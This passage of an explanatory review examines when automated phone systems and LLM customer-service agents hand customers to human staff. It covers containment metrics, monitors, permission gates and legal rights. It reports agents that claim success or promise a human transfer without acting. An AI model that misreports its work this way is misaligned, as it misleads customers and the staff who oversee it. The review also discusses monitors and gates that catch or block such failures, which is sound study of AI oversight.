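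When there is no queue, the rule transfers every caller at once, however good the machine is, because it counts only the caller's time. A company could correct this by counting an operator's work on a call as k seconds of the caller's time and transferring the call only if w + k is below the limit in the table. With k = 60 and a 60% chance of success, the program would keep the caller even if an operator were available.

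Horvitz and Paek describe a fuller version that puts a price on operators' work, callers' time and frustration, and losing a caller who hangs up. They did not test it. To use it, a company would first have to work out those prices and estimate how likely callers are to hang up while waiting in the queue.

### What the VoiceDialer simulations found

Horvitz and Paek trained their models on features of the log, such as the spread of the recogniser's confidence scores and how often the same name appeared among its guesses. Excluding callers who hung up, the models correctly predicted how a call would end 90% of the time at the first step and 75% to 82% of the time at later ones. This was 13 to 23 percentage points better than always predicting the most common ending.

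They then replayed logged calls held out of the training data, assuming waits of up to two minutes. In one simulation, they used calls whose callers had asked for an operator and checked whether the rule would have transferred them sooner. With no wait, it transferred every call sooner, but the share of calls transferred sooner fell as the wait grew. In another, they used all of the more than 2,000 calls that had reached an operator for any reason. The share fell more slowly, and the average time saved was larger but varied more from call to call. With waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds, transfers under the new rule shortened the average call at each of the four steps.

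The savings for individual callers are plausible, but the two simulations that measured early transfers included only calls that had ended with an operator, so they can't show how many callers the rule would have transferred when the machine was about to succeed. Horvitz and Paek also assumed that an operator would solve the problem immediately and that no single transfer would noticeably lengthen the queue. In practice, the program would transfer many callers at once when the queue was empty, and the queue would fill up again. Their 2004 paper combined the predictions with models of call volume and service time, which can represent this effect.

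The rule also leaves out the option of deciding later, as Horvitz and Paek acknowledge. It compares transferring the caller immediately with letting the machine handle the rest of the call, but the machine could also ask one more question and decide after the answer. This may be better than either if the answer is likely to show whether the machine will succeed.

VoiceDialer's logs have the same gap as the AT&T predictor, because none of the five outcomes is a call to the wrong person. If VoiceDialer misrecognized a name and connected the caller to somebody else, the log would presumably have recorded a success, and the models would have learned to predict success for similar calls.

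A learned rule does have one clear advantage over a fixed limit, because it can adjust when speech recognition gets worse. VoiceDialer became worse at recognising names when employees joined and left and nobody updated its pronunciations. If Microsoft retrained its models on recent calls, they would predict fewer successes, and the system would transfer callers sooner. A fixed limit would put callers through the same number of failures however bad the recogniser became.

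### Help without a transfer

A person can also help the machine without taking over the call. No Jitter describes a system from the company Interactions that sends any phrase it can't understand to a member of staff. That person hears only a few seconds of audio, works out what the caller wants or which details the caller gave, and returns control to the machine without ever speaking to the caller. The system also adds the phrase and its interpretation to its training data, so it may need less help later.

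This arrangement works well when the system can't recognize what a caller said. A person can often make out an account number despite an accent or a bad line, and interpreting one phrase takes far less time than handling a whole call. The arrangement does little for a caller whose request the system has no function for, because the helper can identify the request but somebody else still has to deal with it.

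Sending a phrase to a person also depends on the program detecting that it needs help. If the program assigns high confidence to a wrong interpretation, it will not send the phrase to anyone. The AT&T agents could catch such errors because they followed entire calls, and they had instructions to take over if they saw problems with the system's performance. They still did not step in on the 108 wrong-task calls in the test.

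### The appeal of containment

Companies had strong financial reasons to keep callers away from staff. Peterson and Suhm (2005) estimate that agents cost a call centre at least four times as much as everything else combined, in a patent assigned to a Verizon company, *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit*. According to figures from the research firm Forrester, cited in Connections Magazine's *Finding a clear voice in IVR*, a call with an agent costs $5 to $15 and self-service usually costs less than $1. (IVR, or interactive voice response, is the industry's name for automated telephone systems.) McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR* describes a North American financial institution whose system handled more than ten million requests a year and saved about $100 million, or roughly $10 a request.

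The containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a person, is an easy way to track these savings. McKinsey's *Transforming interactive voice response systems in utilities* says that raising containment by 5% to 20% and improving automatic caller identification can cut a call centre's total costs by 10% to 30% within six months. McKinsey advises companies on such projects, so these results are probably not typical.

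A caller who gives up still counts as contained. *IVR Myths Busted*, from the call-centre trade body ICMI, gives an example in which, of 100 callers trying to transfer funds, 50 succeed, 25 hang up and 25 go to an agent. The containment rate is 75%, but only half of the callers have transferred their funds. ICMI wants companies to ask for reports that identify the exact step at which callers leave, because even a correct total doesn't show what to fix.

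Some definitions treat a contained call as a resolved one. Twilio's *IVR analytics*, a guide from a company that sells telephone software, uses containment as another name for the self-service completion rate and defines it as the percentage of callers who resolve their issues. A company that reads its containment figure this way will count every caller who hangs up in frustration as a caller whose problem was solved.

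The logs from the two research systems show how large the gap can be. VoiceDialer kept 58% of its calls away from operators, but 22% of those contained calls were hang-ups. In the How May I Help You test, 104 of the 867 calls passed to agents, so the containment rate was 88%, but the system completed the right task in only 67% of all calls. Almost a quarter of the contained calls failed, and in most of those the system did something the caller hadn't asked for. Neither system was an ordinary commercial service for the public, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

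A company can also raise its containment rate by making people harder to reach. Suppose VoiceDialer had ignored the keys that callers pressed for an operator, and half of those callers had then succeeded while the other half hung up. Containment would have risen from 58% to 83%, but one more caller in eight would have got nothing. These numbers are invented, but managers create this incentive when they judge a system by containment alone.

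The damage may appear only later. Dean (2008) surveyed customers for *What's wrong with IVR self-service* and found that frustration with automated phone systems lowered their opinion of the whole company. But containment and customer satisfaction can rise together. When the financial institution in McKinsey's example redesigned its system around customers' needs, containment rose by 2% to 5% and satisfaction by 10% to 25%.

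### Measuring the time saved

Peterson and Suhm proposed measuring how much of an agent's work the system did, whether or not the caller later reached an agent. Their method sorts calls by the tasks that the system completed, such as taking an account number or reading out a balance. The average saving per call is

f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + … + fₙbₙ

where fᵢ is the share of calls of type i and bᵢ is the agent time saved on each. In their example, a caller gives an account number, which saves 15 seconds, hears some information, which saves another 40, and then goes to an agent. The system has saved 55 seconds, although the containment rate would count this call as a failure. A caller who hangs up without learning anything adds nothing to the total.

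The patent illustrates the method with 3,636 calls to a hypothetical call centre. The system fully handles 2% of them, and callers abandon another 18.7% without getting anything useful. Containment would count both groups, even though about nine in ten of those callers got no help. By Peterson and Suhm's measure, the benefit is 13.4 seconds of agent time per call.

That total includes a deduction for transfers to the wrong department, since an agent has to listen to the caller before discovering the mistake. A study by Suhm and colleagues, which Human Factors International summarises, found that avoiding a misdirected transfer saves about 164 seconds, because callers don't have to explain their problem again to each new agent. The study also found that callers reached the right place more often when they could describe their problem in their own words than when they used a touch-tone menu.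 No Jitter recommends giving the agent a transcript of the automated part of the call, which would spare callers some repetition even after a misdirected transfer.

This measure is better than containment for deciding whether a transfer was a waste, but it is still weak evidence of whether the caller's problem was solved. Peterson and Suhm found out why people had really called by listening to what they told the agent. Callers who never reach an agent have no such conversation, so the method uses the point they reached in the menus as evidence that the system completed a task. It would probably have counted the call about a bill as fully automated and credited the system with saving the agent's time.

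## Handoff to people in LLM customer service

Telephone systems usually transferred callers after failing to understand them several times in a row. LLM agents rarely produce failures that a program can count, because they interpret almost any message and answer it fluently. Companies therefore rely on the model, or on other software that monitors it, to decide when a customer needs a person.

### How the transfer works

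In a common design, the agent hands a conversation to a person by calling a transfer tool, just as it would call a tool to issue a refund. Ordinary software then puts the conversation in a queue for staff. The system prompt describes when to use the transfer tool, for example when a customer asks for a person or wants something the agent isn't authorized to grant.

A model can also tell a customer that a colleague will take over but never call the transfer tool. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb redesigned its support assistant partly for this reason. The main model now decides what to do, including whether to transfer the customer to a person, and a smaller model writes the reply but cannot start a transfer. Separate detectors send safety-related messages to staff regardless of what the main model decides.

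Airbnb compared the two designs on about 1,300 users each. Replies that offered to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49% of turns, while the rate of actual handoffs fell only slightly, from 8.56% to 8.20%. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the new assistant does not keep people from reaching staff. But if the handoff rate is a share of users, the test was too small to rule out a drop of two percentage points.

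A company can also have a second model follow the conversation and decide when to hand it off. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor they built for the British bank NatWest, whose main agent sorts reports of suspicious payments into fraud, scams and disputes. The monitor looks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, and directs them elsewhere, such as to a specialist team's phone line. In internal tests, it caught more than 90% of the cases that needed a handoff, and more than 90% of its handoffs were correct. But the bank measured this with a set of trigger phrases, and customers in distress may not say anything as easy to recognise.

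Giving out a phone number is a weak form of handoff, since the customer has to start again. *SCOPE* (2026) doesn't count it as escalation. Its test requires a live transfer, a ticket for a specialist, a promise that a person will make contact, or a link to immediate live chat.

The person who takes over also needs to know what has happened. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passing on the original request word for word, what the agent tried, why it stopped, the saved state of the task, and a suggested next step labelled as a suggestion. The customer's exact words matter because an agent that has misunderstood the customer will probably repeat the mistake in its summary. In the How May I Help You call about a bill, for example, the operator might have read in a summary that the caller wanted to charge a call to a third number.

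Commercial products already pass on this kind of material. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce transfer the conversation history, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. The paper does not show that any of the three checks whether the person taking over has understood it.

### Failures that look like ordinary replies

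An agent that reports success after doing nothing gives the customer no reason to ask for a person. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) therefore graded voice agents on both what they said and what they did. Simulated callers phoned a fictional bank's card service, and an LLM judge compared each conversation with the log of tool calls. Eleven agents took 300 calls each and handled 63.1% of them correctly overall, with individual agents ranging from 43.0% to 71.0%. Only 1.7% of the calls failed to connect, so most failures happened during the conversation. About a third of the scenarios put adversarial pressure on the agent, which makes the test harder than ordinary work. Veris AI, which operates the simulation platform, ran the study.

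A monitor could in principle catch such failures. Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, trained a small language model to check a chatbot's replies before the user sees them. For each reply, this monitor gives a verdict, a confidence score and a written reason. If it reports a breakdown with enough confidence, a larger model rewrites the reply and the monitor checks the new version. "Escalate" here means calling a larger model rather than a person. The researchers report that the arrangement cut running costs by 54%.

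The monitor was right 81.5% of the time on English chats in which 15 to 30 people had labelled each reply, compared with 73.2% for the same model before training. The labels mostly concern coherence. In the paper's example of a breakdown, an assistant says it is nice to go shopping alone and later says it is fun to go with somebody. An invented refund policy might not contradict anything earlier in the chat, so a monitor for incoherence could easily miss it.

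Ghassel and colleagues also tested the monitor on BETOLD, a collection of 13,524 service calls. About a third were failures, in which the caller hung up late or asked to be forwarded to a person. The monitor classified 67.2% of calls correctly, about what it would have scored by predicting success every time. Based on its other scores, it would catch about 24 of the 33 failures in 100 such calls and raise about 24 false alarms. GPT-4o, given four examples, would catch about 19 failures and raise about 8 false alarms. The collection replaces the speakers' words with labels to protect privacy, which makes the task harder. But both models received the entire call, whereas AT&T's predictor had to give its warning after two exchanges, while a transfer could still help.

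### Too early, too late or not at all

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether models weigh the two kinds of error sensibly. It applied the same rule as for confirmation questions, but counted staff time instead of the caller's time. If an error is four times as bad as a handoff, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%.

Eight models made predictions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences, then chose whether to act or escalate. Each case came with a stated accuracy, such as "91% of applications were approved" for applicants with high credit scores. The estimated accuracy at which a model would escalate half of its decisions was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. When no accuracy was stated, models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

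Instructions helped some models. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7% of the time at first, 75.8% when told that an error was four times as bad as escalating, and 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. A small Qwen model trained to work through the calculation was right almost every time, but only about 84% of the time when it wasn't given an accuracy figure. A customer-service agent has no such figure for how likely it is to have understood a complaint, so training would probably work less well there than it did in these tests.

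Benchmarks for service agents define bad transfers in different ways. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) counts a transfer as a failure if the agent could have completed or refused the request itself. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) penalises an agent that ignores a customer's request for a person. It also warns that an agent can lower its rate of false statements just by handing off more often.

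The same transfer can look too early or too late. *XYEval* (2026) describes a run in which a telecoms customer with a messaging fault says that a human agent could fix it. The LLM agent insists on more checks and transfers the customer only after these fail and the customer demands a person. *XYEval* presents this as the LLM agent giving in to persistent pressure, but the customer might reasonably say that it should have transferred them sooner.

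Transfer scores can also depend on flaws in the simulated customer. Annotators found eight errors by the simulated customer in a sample of telecoms conversations from τ²-bench. In all eight, the simulated customer ended the chat before the agent could call the transfer tool.

Changing how a benchmark weights missed and needless escalations can reverse its ranking of agents. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) gives one point for each correct decision and deducts one for a needless escalation and five for a missed one. Of its 320 invented test cases, 100 need a person. An agent that always escalated would score 100 − 220 = −120, and one that never did would score 220 − 500 = −280. If the deduction were one point for either error, the agent that never escalated would score +120, while the other would still score −120. The five-to-one ratio is a choice rather than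 an estimate of harm to patients, and the study tests ratios up to twenty to one.

### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and a doctor's receptionist

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant. It didn't publish figures showing how much quality had fallen or whether poor handoffs were to blame.

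Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and admitted that it had not adequately considered everything relevant when it decided the jobs were unnecessary. The union was a party to the dispute, but the reversal supports its main point that the bank still needed these workers.

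In the third case, a 71-year-old British woman who had had a stroke said that she tried five times to book a doctor's appointment and that the practice's AI receptionist could not understand her. The practice later withdrew the tool. *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026) traces the story to a BBC report and an opinion piece in *Inc.* by Tomas Gorny, whose company, Nextiva, sells business communications. Corbeels notes that the reporting does not establish how often such failures happened or whether other patients had the same problem.

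Other patients have made similar complaints. Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026) reports that a system called EMMA struggled with local speech in Rotherham, and that frustrated patients had contacted the watchdog Healthwatch Rotherham. Landymore's *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (2026) reports that some people gave up on seeing a doctor. It is unclear whether the woman's practice used EMMA. Her account shows that speech recognition can still fail completely for some callers. The old rule of transferring a caller after three failures would have helped here if the program could detect that it had not understood and somebody was available to answer.

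Surveys provide little evidence of how common such experiences are. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,001 American adults in which 25.9% named a bot that doesn't understand them as their worst customer-service problem, slightly more than named long waits. Parloa, which sells AI service agents, paid for the poll and stands to gain if people think existing bots are bad.

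### Legal rights to reach a person

US federal law gives customers no general right to speak to a person, but the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 requires airlines to offer free access to live agents at all hours, by telephone, chat or text. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill proposed in the Senate in July 2025, would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request.

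European Union law gives consumers a right to human contact in one sector, financial services. Since 19 June 2026, under Directive 2023/2673, consumers who buy these services at a distance can ask to deal with a person before they sign if the company uses online tools such as chatbots. After signing, they have this right only in justified cases. The General Data Protection Regulation also lets people request human intervention in certain important decisions that are fully automated, such as a loan refusal, but this does not cover an ordinary service call. The AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, but this disclosure does not give customers a way to reach a person. The European Commission has considered a broader right to human contact while preparing its Digital Fairness Act, but this has not yet become law.

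Spain has gone further with Law 10/2025 on customer service, which took effect on 28 December 2025. It covers utilities, transport, telecoms and other basic services, as well as large companies in other sectors. These companies may not rely on automated systems alone and must let customers speak to a person if they ask. They must also answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. Companies have until late December 2026 to comply.

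A right to ask for a person mainly helps customers who know that something has gone wrong. A customer who believes a false statement that a refund was issued has no reason to ask for a person until the money fails to arrive.

### When the person cannot help

Reaching a person doesn't guarantee a solution. The person may have too many other customers, know too little about the case, or lack the authority to resolve it. When Jake Moffatt took the bereavement-fare dispute to Air Canada's staff, the airline still refused to pay until a tribunal ordered it to.

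The best evidence comes from an August 2024 field experiment at Alibaba, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 service workers on the shopping site Taobao to supervise an LLM agent that handled routine chats, while they continued to answer other chats themselves. Workers could take over from the agent at any time, and an algorithm also called them in when the agent could not solve a problem or the customer seemed frustrated.

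Ratings of the routine chats fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, with no clear change in how often customers came back about the same issue. Wang and colleagues then matched 11,069 chats started by the agent to similar chats handled entirely by people.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm called in a worker for a technical problem | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
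| Algorithm called in a worker for a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (may be chance) | Down 0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

(The paper gives somewhat different percentages for length because it reads changes in a logarithm directly as percentages.)

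So workers could make up for the agent's technical limits, although they took longer. They did much worse with customers who were already frustrated. After taking over these chats, they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical problem, and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought they couldn't turn these chats around, and recommend that workers take over sooner.

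However, the comparison exaggerates the harm from late transfers. Only the workers were assigned at random. The researchers selected the frustrated customers' chats because they had gone badly, then compared them with similar chats in general, many of which had presumably gone well. Some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy even if a person had handled their chat from the start. Workers' effort also differed only modestly between kinds of chat. Earlier intervention is still a sensible recommendation, but the experiment does not show how much it would help.

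Earlier intervention also means more work for staff. In the simplest model of a queue, with one worker and random arrivals and handling times, the average wait is

u / (1 − u) × average handling time

where u is the share of the worker's time that is taken up. At 80%, a customer waits four times the length of an average case, and at 90%, nine times. An eighth more transfers would therefore more than double the wait. Large teams have shorter waits, but theirs also rise steeply as spare capacity runs out. A company that makes its agent more cautious without adding staff may simply move the failure into the queue.

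How companies organise the work matters too. Wang and colleagues point out that specialist supervisors might notice trouble sooner, but would spend their days with angry customers and could lose touch with ordinary cases. Alibaba's workers, who both supervised the AI and handled chats themselves, received slightly better ratings on the chats they handled alone. Their pay may have worked against the handoffs, since it included a quality bonus for the chats they handled alone but depended only on volume for the routine ones.

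Staff also lack knowledge of the case when they take over a chat. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures whether agents ask for help at the right time, using a simulated colleague who gives the correct answer to any relevant question. Real staff may have to read a long chat first, often while other customers wait. On Taobao, workers had about three chats open at once. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) models when it is better to stay with a customer until an expert takes over, known as a warm transfer, and when to pass them on without an introduction. The better choice depends on whether an expert is free and whether other customers are waiting, so a company short of staff has reason to skip the introduction even when a complicated case needs it.

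Handing chats to people is still useful. At Alibaba it preserved quality in the largest group of transferred chats, and those workers had procedures to follow and could complete the case themselves. An employee who can only read out the same policy as the agent can correct a misunderstanding but adds little for a customer who needs an exception. A company that wants its handoffs to settle disputes has to let someone who receives them approve a refund or reverse the agent's action.

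## Which design constraints carry over to LLM agents

The argument for borrowing from spoken dialogue systems has three premises, and each faces a serious objection. The first is that the older systems stayed within their limits because of how they were designed, not because they understood callers well. The second is that developers can put an LLM inside the same kind of structure. The third is that the resulting agent is still useful enough to be worth running. If all three are true, a company can let a model handle the conversation while ordinary code decides what happens to the customer's money.

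### Limits without good understanding

The How May I Help You system understood less than two thirds of what callers said, yet no caller could get it to do anything outside its list of tasks. Better speech recognition would have reduced its mistakes without changing the list. Companies also had business reasons to want such limits. Williams explains in *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems* that commercial systems had to guarantee that they would follow business rules, such as verifying a password before giving access to an account. Penalising a learning system for breaking a rule was not enough, because a penalty expressed only a preference and the business needed a constraint. A rule in an LLM's system prompt has much the same weakness, since it makes a breach less likely but does not prevent one.

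A sceptic could answer that the older systems did little harm only because their tasks were nearly harmless. Their structure also didn't prevent the call about a bill or the recording that Alexa sent from Portland, because every step in both cases was permitted.

A fixed structure limits the worst outcome a spoken dialogue system can cause, but it doesn't limit how often the system picks the wrong item from its list. Designers deliberately chose harmless tasks, and the structure kept the system to them. AT&T sent all other requests to an operator. If a company adds account closure to its LLM agent's list, it should expect the agent to close some accounts by mistake.

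### Williams's controller

Around 2008, most commercial systems used a hand-written controller that selected one action at each point in the call. Researchers had also built controllers that learned what to do from simulated calls. These coped better with recognition errors, but they could choose any action at any time. In 2008, Williams combined the two, so that the hand-written controller listed the permitted actions and the learned controller chose among them.

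The test system was a voice dialler for 50,000 AT&T employees. Whenever the caller spoke, the program re-estimated how likely the caller was to want each employee. The hand-written controller then listed the permitted actions. On the first turn, the system could only ask for a name. If several employees shared the most likely name, it could ask for a city. It could put the call through only after it had tried to confirm the name.

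The learned policy estimated the long-term value of each permitted action and took the best one:

chosen action = the action a in G(n) with the highest Q(x, a)

Here n is the current state of the call, G(n) is the list of permitted actions, x is a short description of the situation that includes the probability that the top name is right, and Q is the estimated value. In training, the system lost 1 point for each action, gained 20 for a correct transfer and lost 20 for an incorrect one. The 40-point difference between a correct and an incorrect transfer equaled the penalty for 40 extra actions, so training favored checking the name when it was uncertain. An unconfirmed transfer was not on the list of permitted actions, so the system could not make one even if the policy wrongly gave it the highest value.

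Williams compared this system with the hand-written controller alone and with a learned policy that could take any action. Each handled 1,000 simulated calls. With enough training, both learned versions completed more tasks than the hand-written one, and they did about equally well. The restricted version needed far fewer training calls to reach that level, and its results varied less between training runs. The restrictions did not reduce final performance, probably because they mostly ruled out actions that a good policy would have avoided. AT&T Labs put one version on its internal phone system, but the paper has no results from real callers.

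### An LLM in the same position

The software company Rasa divides the work with an LLM in a similar way. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the model reads the conversation and translates the latest message into commands from a short list. "I want to transfer $55 to John" becomes one command that starts the money-transfer procedure and two that fill in the recipient and the amount. The model can also issue commands to cancel a procedure, ask which of several procedures the customer means, or hand the conversation to a person.

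The model interprets what the customer wants, but ordinary code validates the model's commands and runs the procedure, so the model cannot skip a step. For a money transfer, the code checks the balance, asks for final confirmation and only then sends the money. In one test conversation, the customer answers the confirmation question by changing the amount from $100 to $110, and the code updates the amount and asks again.

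Developers can also leave the model free to propose tool calls and put a gate between the model and the tools. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs about them. It allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

- at least one permission covers the call;
- every requirement that applies is met;
- no prohibition applies;
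- every check runs without an error.

Because of the last condition, the gate blocks a call when evidence is missing. Sankar and colleagues proved that the gate's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules, though the proof does not show that the rules are the right ones.

Suppose a shop uses such a gate, and the customer who bought the $40 lamp and the $400 chair on separate orders wants a refund for the lamp, which arrived broken. The model finds the lamp's order and proposes a refund command with two fields, the order number and the amount. The command has no field where the model could state that somebody has approved the refund. The program then makes four checks, using its own records rather than anything the model or the customer has written.

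| Check | Evidence the program uses | Lamp, $40 | Chair, $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The customer's login and the owner of the order | Passes | Passes |
| State | Delivery and purchase dates, and earlier refunds | Passes | Passes |
| Limit | Total refunds on the order, at most $100 without a manager | Passes | Fails |
| Approval | The customer's click below the item and amount | Customer agrees | Program does not ask |

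When the shop refunds the lamp, the program records the refund as pending before it contacts the payment system, so the model can't pay the customer twice by retrying after a delay. Sankar and colleagues' gate does the same with the calls it admits.

The customer then asks for a $400 refund for the chair and writes that a manager has already agreed. If the model treats this as true and proposes the refund, the program checks the shop's records for the manager's approval, finds none and blocks the command. It also sends the model the rule that applied, so the model can explain the problem and offer to ask a manager.

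The model might instead propose four refunds of $100 each. The customer wants the money and would approve them all. But the limit applies to the order's total, so the first refund passes, the second fails, and the shop loses $100. If the developer had set the limit for each command, all four would have passed and the shop would have lost $400.

None of these checks would stop the model from refunding the wrong $40 order, though the customer might notice the mistake on the approval screen. Otherwise, the outcome would resemble the call about a bill.

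### Writing the rules

The main objection to the second premise is that somebody has to turn a company's written policy into code, which is easy to get wrong. When Yu and colleagues had an LLM draft the rules for τ²-bench, their automatic checks found structural faults in 36.7% of the airline rules and 13.2% of the shop rules. A stronger model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

A rule can also run without errors but misstate the policy it came from. One telecoms policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are needed. Yu and colleagues found the error by running the rule on recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

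That test is also the best reply to the objection. A faulty rule makes the same mistake every time, so developers can find it before customers do and correct it once. When a model overlooks an instruction in one conversation and follows it in the next, developers have no comparable fix. Writing and correcting the rules is manageable for a single service, at least in a benchmark. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules and 583 lines of code for the 43 tools in three τ²-bench services, and reviewed and corrected the rules by hand.

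Some parts of a policy are hard to put into code, though. A program can easily check that a customer clicked a button, but not that the agent explained a cancellation fee properly. *Think Before You Act* (2026) turns such requirements into questions, such as whether the agent listed the details of a cancellation and the user said yes. An independent reviewer answers them before any tool call that changes the database. If the reviewer is another LLM, these checks are only as reliable as its judgement.

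### Does enough usefulness survive?

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against the third premise in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 procedures for booking travel, troubleshooting Zoom and handling insurance claims. In one version, the model had the whole procedure in its prompt and managed the conversation itself. In the other, a program built with the LangGraph framework gave the model instructions for one step at a time and used extra model calls to choose the next step. Each version had 200 conversations per procedure with simulated customers.

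| Procedure | Failed with the whole procedure in the prompt | Failed with step-by-step control |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 11.5% | 24.0% |
| Zoom support | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Insurance | 5.0% | 17.0% |

The judge was also a Claude model, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score all the conversations again. The differences were smaller in some respects, but the simpler version still scored higher for task success, accuracy and consistency. In one travel conversation, the step-by-step version treated a budget of €2,600 per person as the total for four people.

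This result is a good reason not to hide most of a procedure from a capable model. It is weaker evidence against a gate that checks the model's proposed actions, because the step-by-step program controlled what the model read, and a model still chose the next step. Neither version had tools that could change anything, so the experiment could not measure unauthorised actions. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that outside control may still help when agents use tools. A developer could therefore give the model the whole procedure and have code check only the actions it proposes.

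Sankar and colleagues tested that design more directly by adding a gate to agents on τ²-bench, using five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 changes that the coded rules forbade. The gate guarantees that no such changes go through, and none did. An LLM judge that read the original policy provides a more independent measure. The share of conversations in which it found a violation fell from 9.7% to 6.5% when the gate explained its refusals. Task success went from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

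According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), 24 of the 50 tasks in the airline test require the agent to refuse, so an agent that changed nothing could in principle pass 48%. Yu and colleagues' gate seemed to improve the agent's success rate, to 47.6%, but the gated agent made only a third as many changes as the agent without a gate. This result shows that the gate blocked bad changes but gives little evidence that the agent could still make good ones.

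The shop is a better test because the agent made almost as many changes with the gate (582) as without it (611). With the gate, the share of runs that completed the task without breaking any checked rule rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. Under the looser reading, in which one yes can cover several changes, the share was already 47.1% without the gate, so the gate made almost no difference. Under either reading, the agent was about as useful with the gate as without it.

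Restricting permissions can also make agents much less useful. In a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of attacks through the user's own messages fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Task success did not fall in the telecoms part, where the legitimate tasks required no changes to records. The third premise therefore holds when a company can specify in advance which permissions a job needs. Sankar and colleagues did not test how much protection remains on this benchmark when agents have the permissions they need.

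### Other comparisons, and what they leave untested

Bocklisch and colleagues built an assistant for a travel rewards bank account, once with their LLM system and once with a traditional intent classifier. The LLM version passed 95.8% of 71 test conversations, and the traditional version passed 47.9%. This is good evidence that an LLM can improve a structured system, but the study did not compare either version with an agent that relied on a prompt alone. The team also used the tests as a guide while building both versions and did not test how well either handled the varied wording of real customers.

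Rasa's *Cut AI Assistant Costs by 77.8% with Business Logic-Enhanced LLMs* (2024) is closer to the comparison a company would want. Rasa took an airline assistant from a LangGraph tutorial, in which the model handled both conversation and business rules, and rebuilt it with its own system. Both versions used GPT-4. The tutorial assistant took an average of 7.4 seconds per message, compared with 2.08 for Rasa's version, and cost more than twice as much. Four of the tutorial assistant's five sample conversations had problems, including one in which it offered a hotel stay that began on April 22 and ended on April 20.

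Rasa sells the system that won the comparison, which used only five conversations and GPT-4, now an old model. The competing system came from a tutorial, so it was a weak baseline. Rasa's system passed its own automated tests, but the company did not publish an equivalent count of problem-free conversations for it. The measured savings also exclude the work of writing the business process in a formal language, which developers have to do first and which Rasa acknowledges elsewhere.

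LangGraph lost in both Rasa's comparison and Dennis and colleagues', but for opposite reasons. Rasa criticised a LangGraph assistant for leaving too much to the model, while Dennis and colleagues criticised one for controlling it too closely. The choice of framework is therefore a poor guide to how much of the older structure an agent has.

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 500 support scenarios based on real company transcripts. Each agent received one procedure and a limited set of tools. A program checked whether the agent called the required tools, recovered from any call to an unavailable tool, and ended the conversation. GPT-5.4, the best model, passed these checks 90.6% of the time. Five LLM judges, who also considered whether the agent followed the procedure and solved the problem,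 passed GPT-5.4 only 45.0% of the time on average.

An agent can stay within a narrow set of tools and still do the job badly. Pass rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from 33.8% to 58.6% depending on the judge, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The study also doesn't show whether code would have managed the procedure better, because the model managed it in every case.

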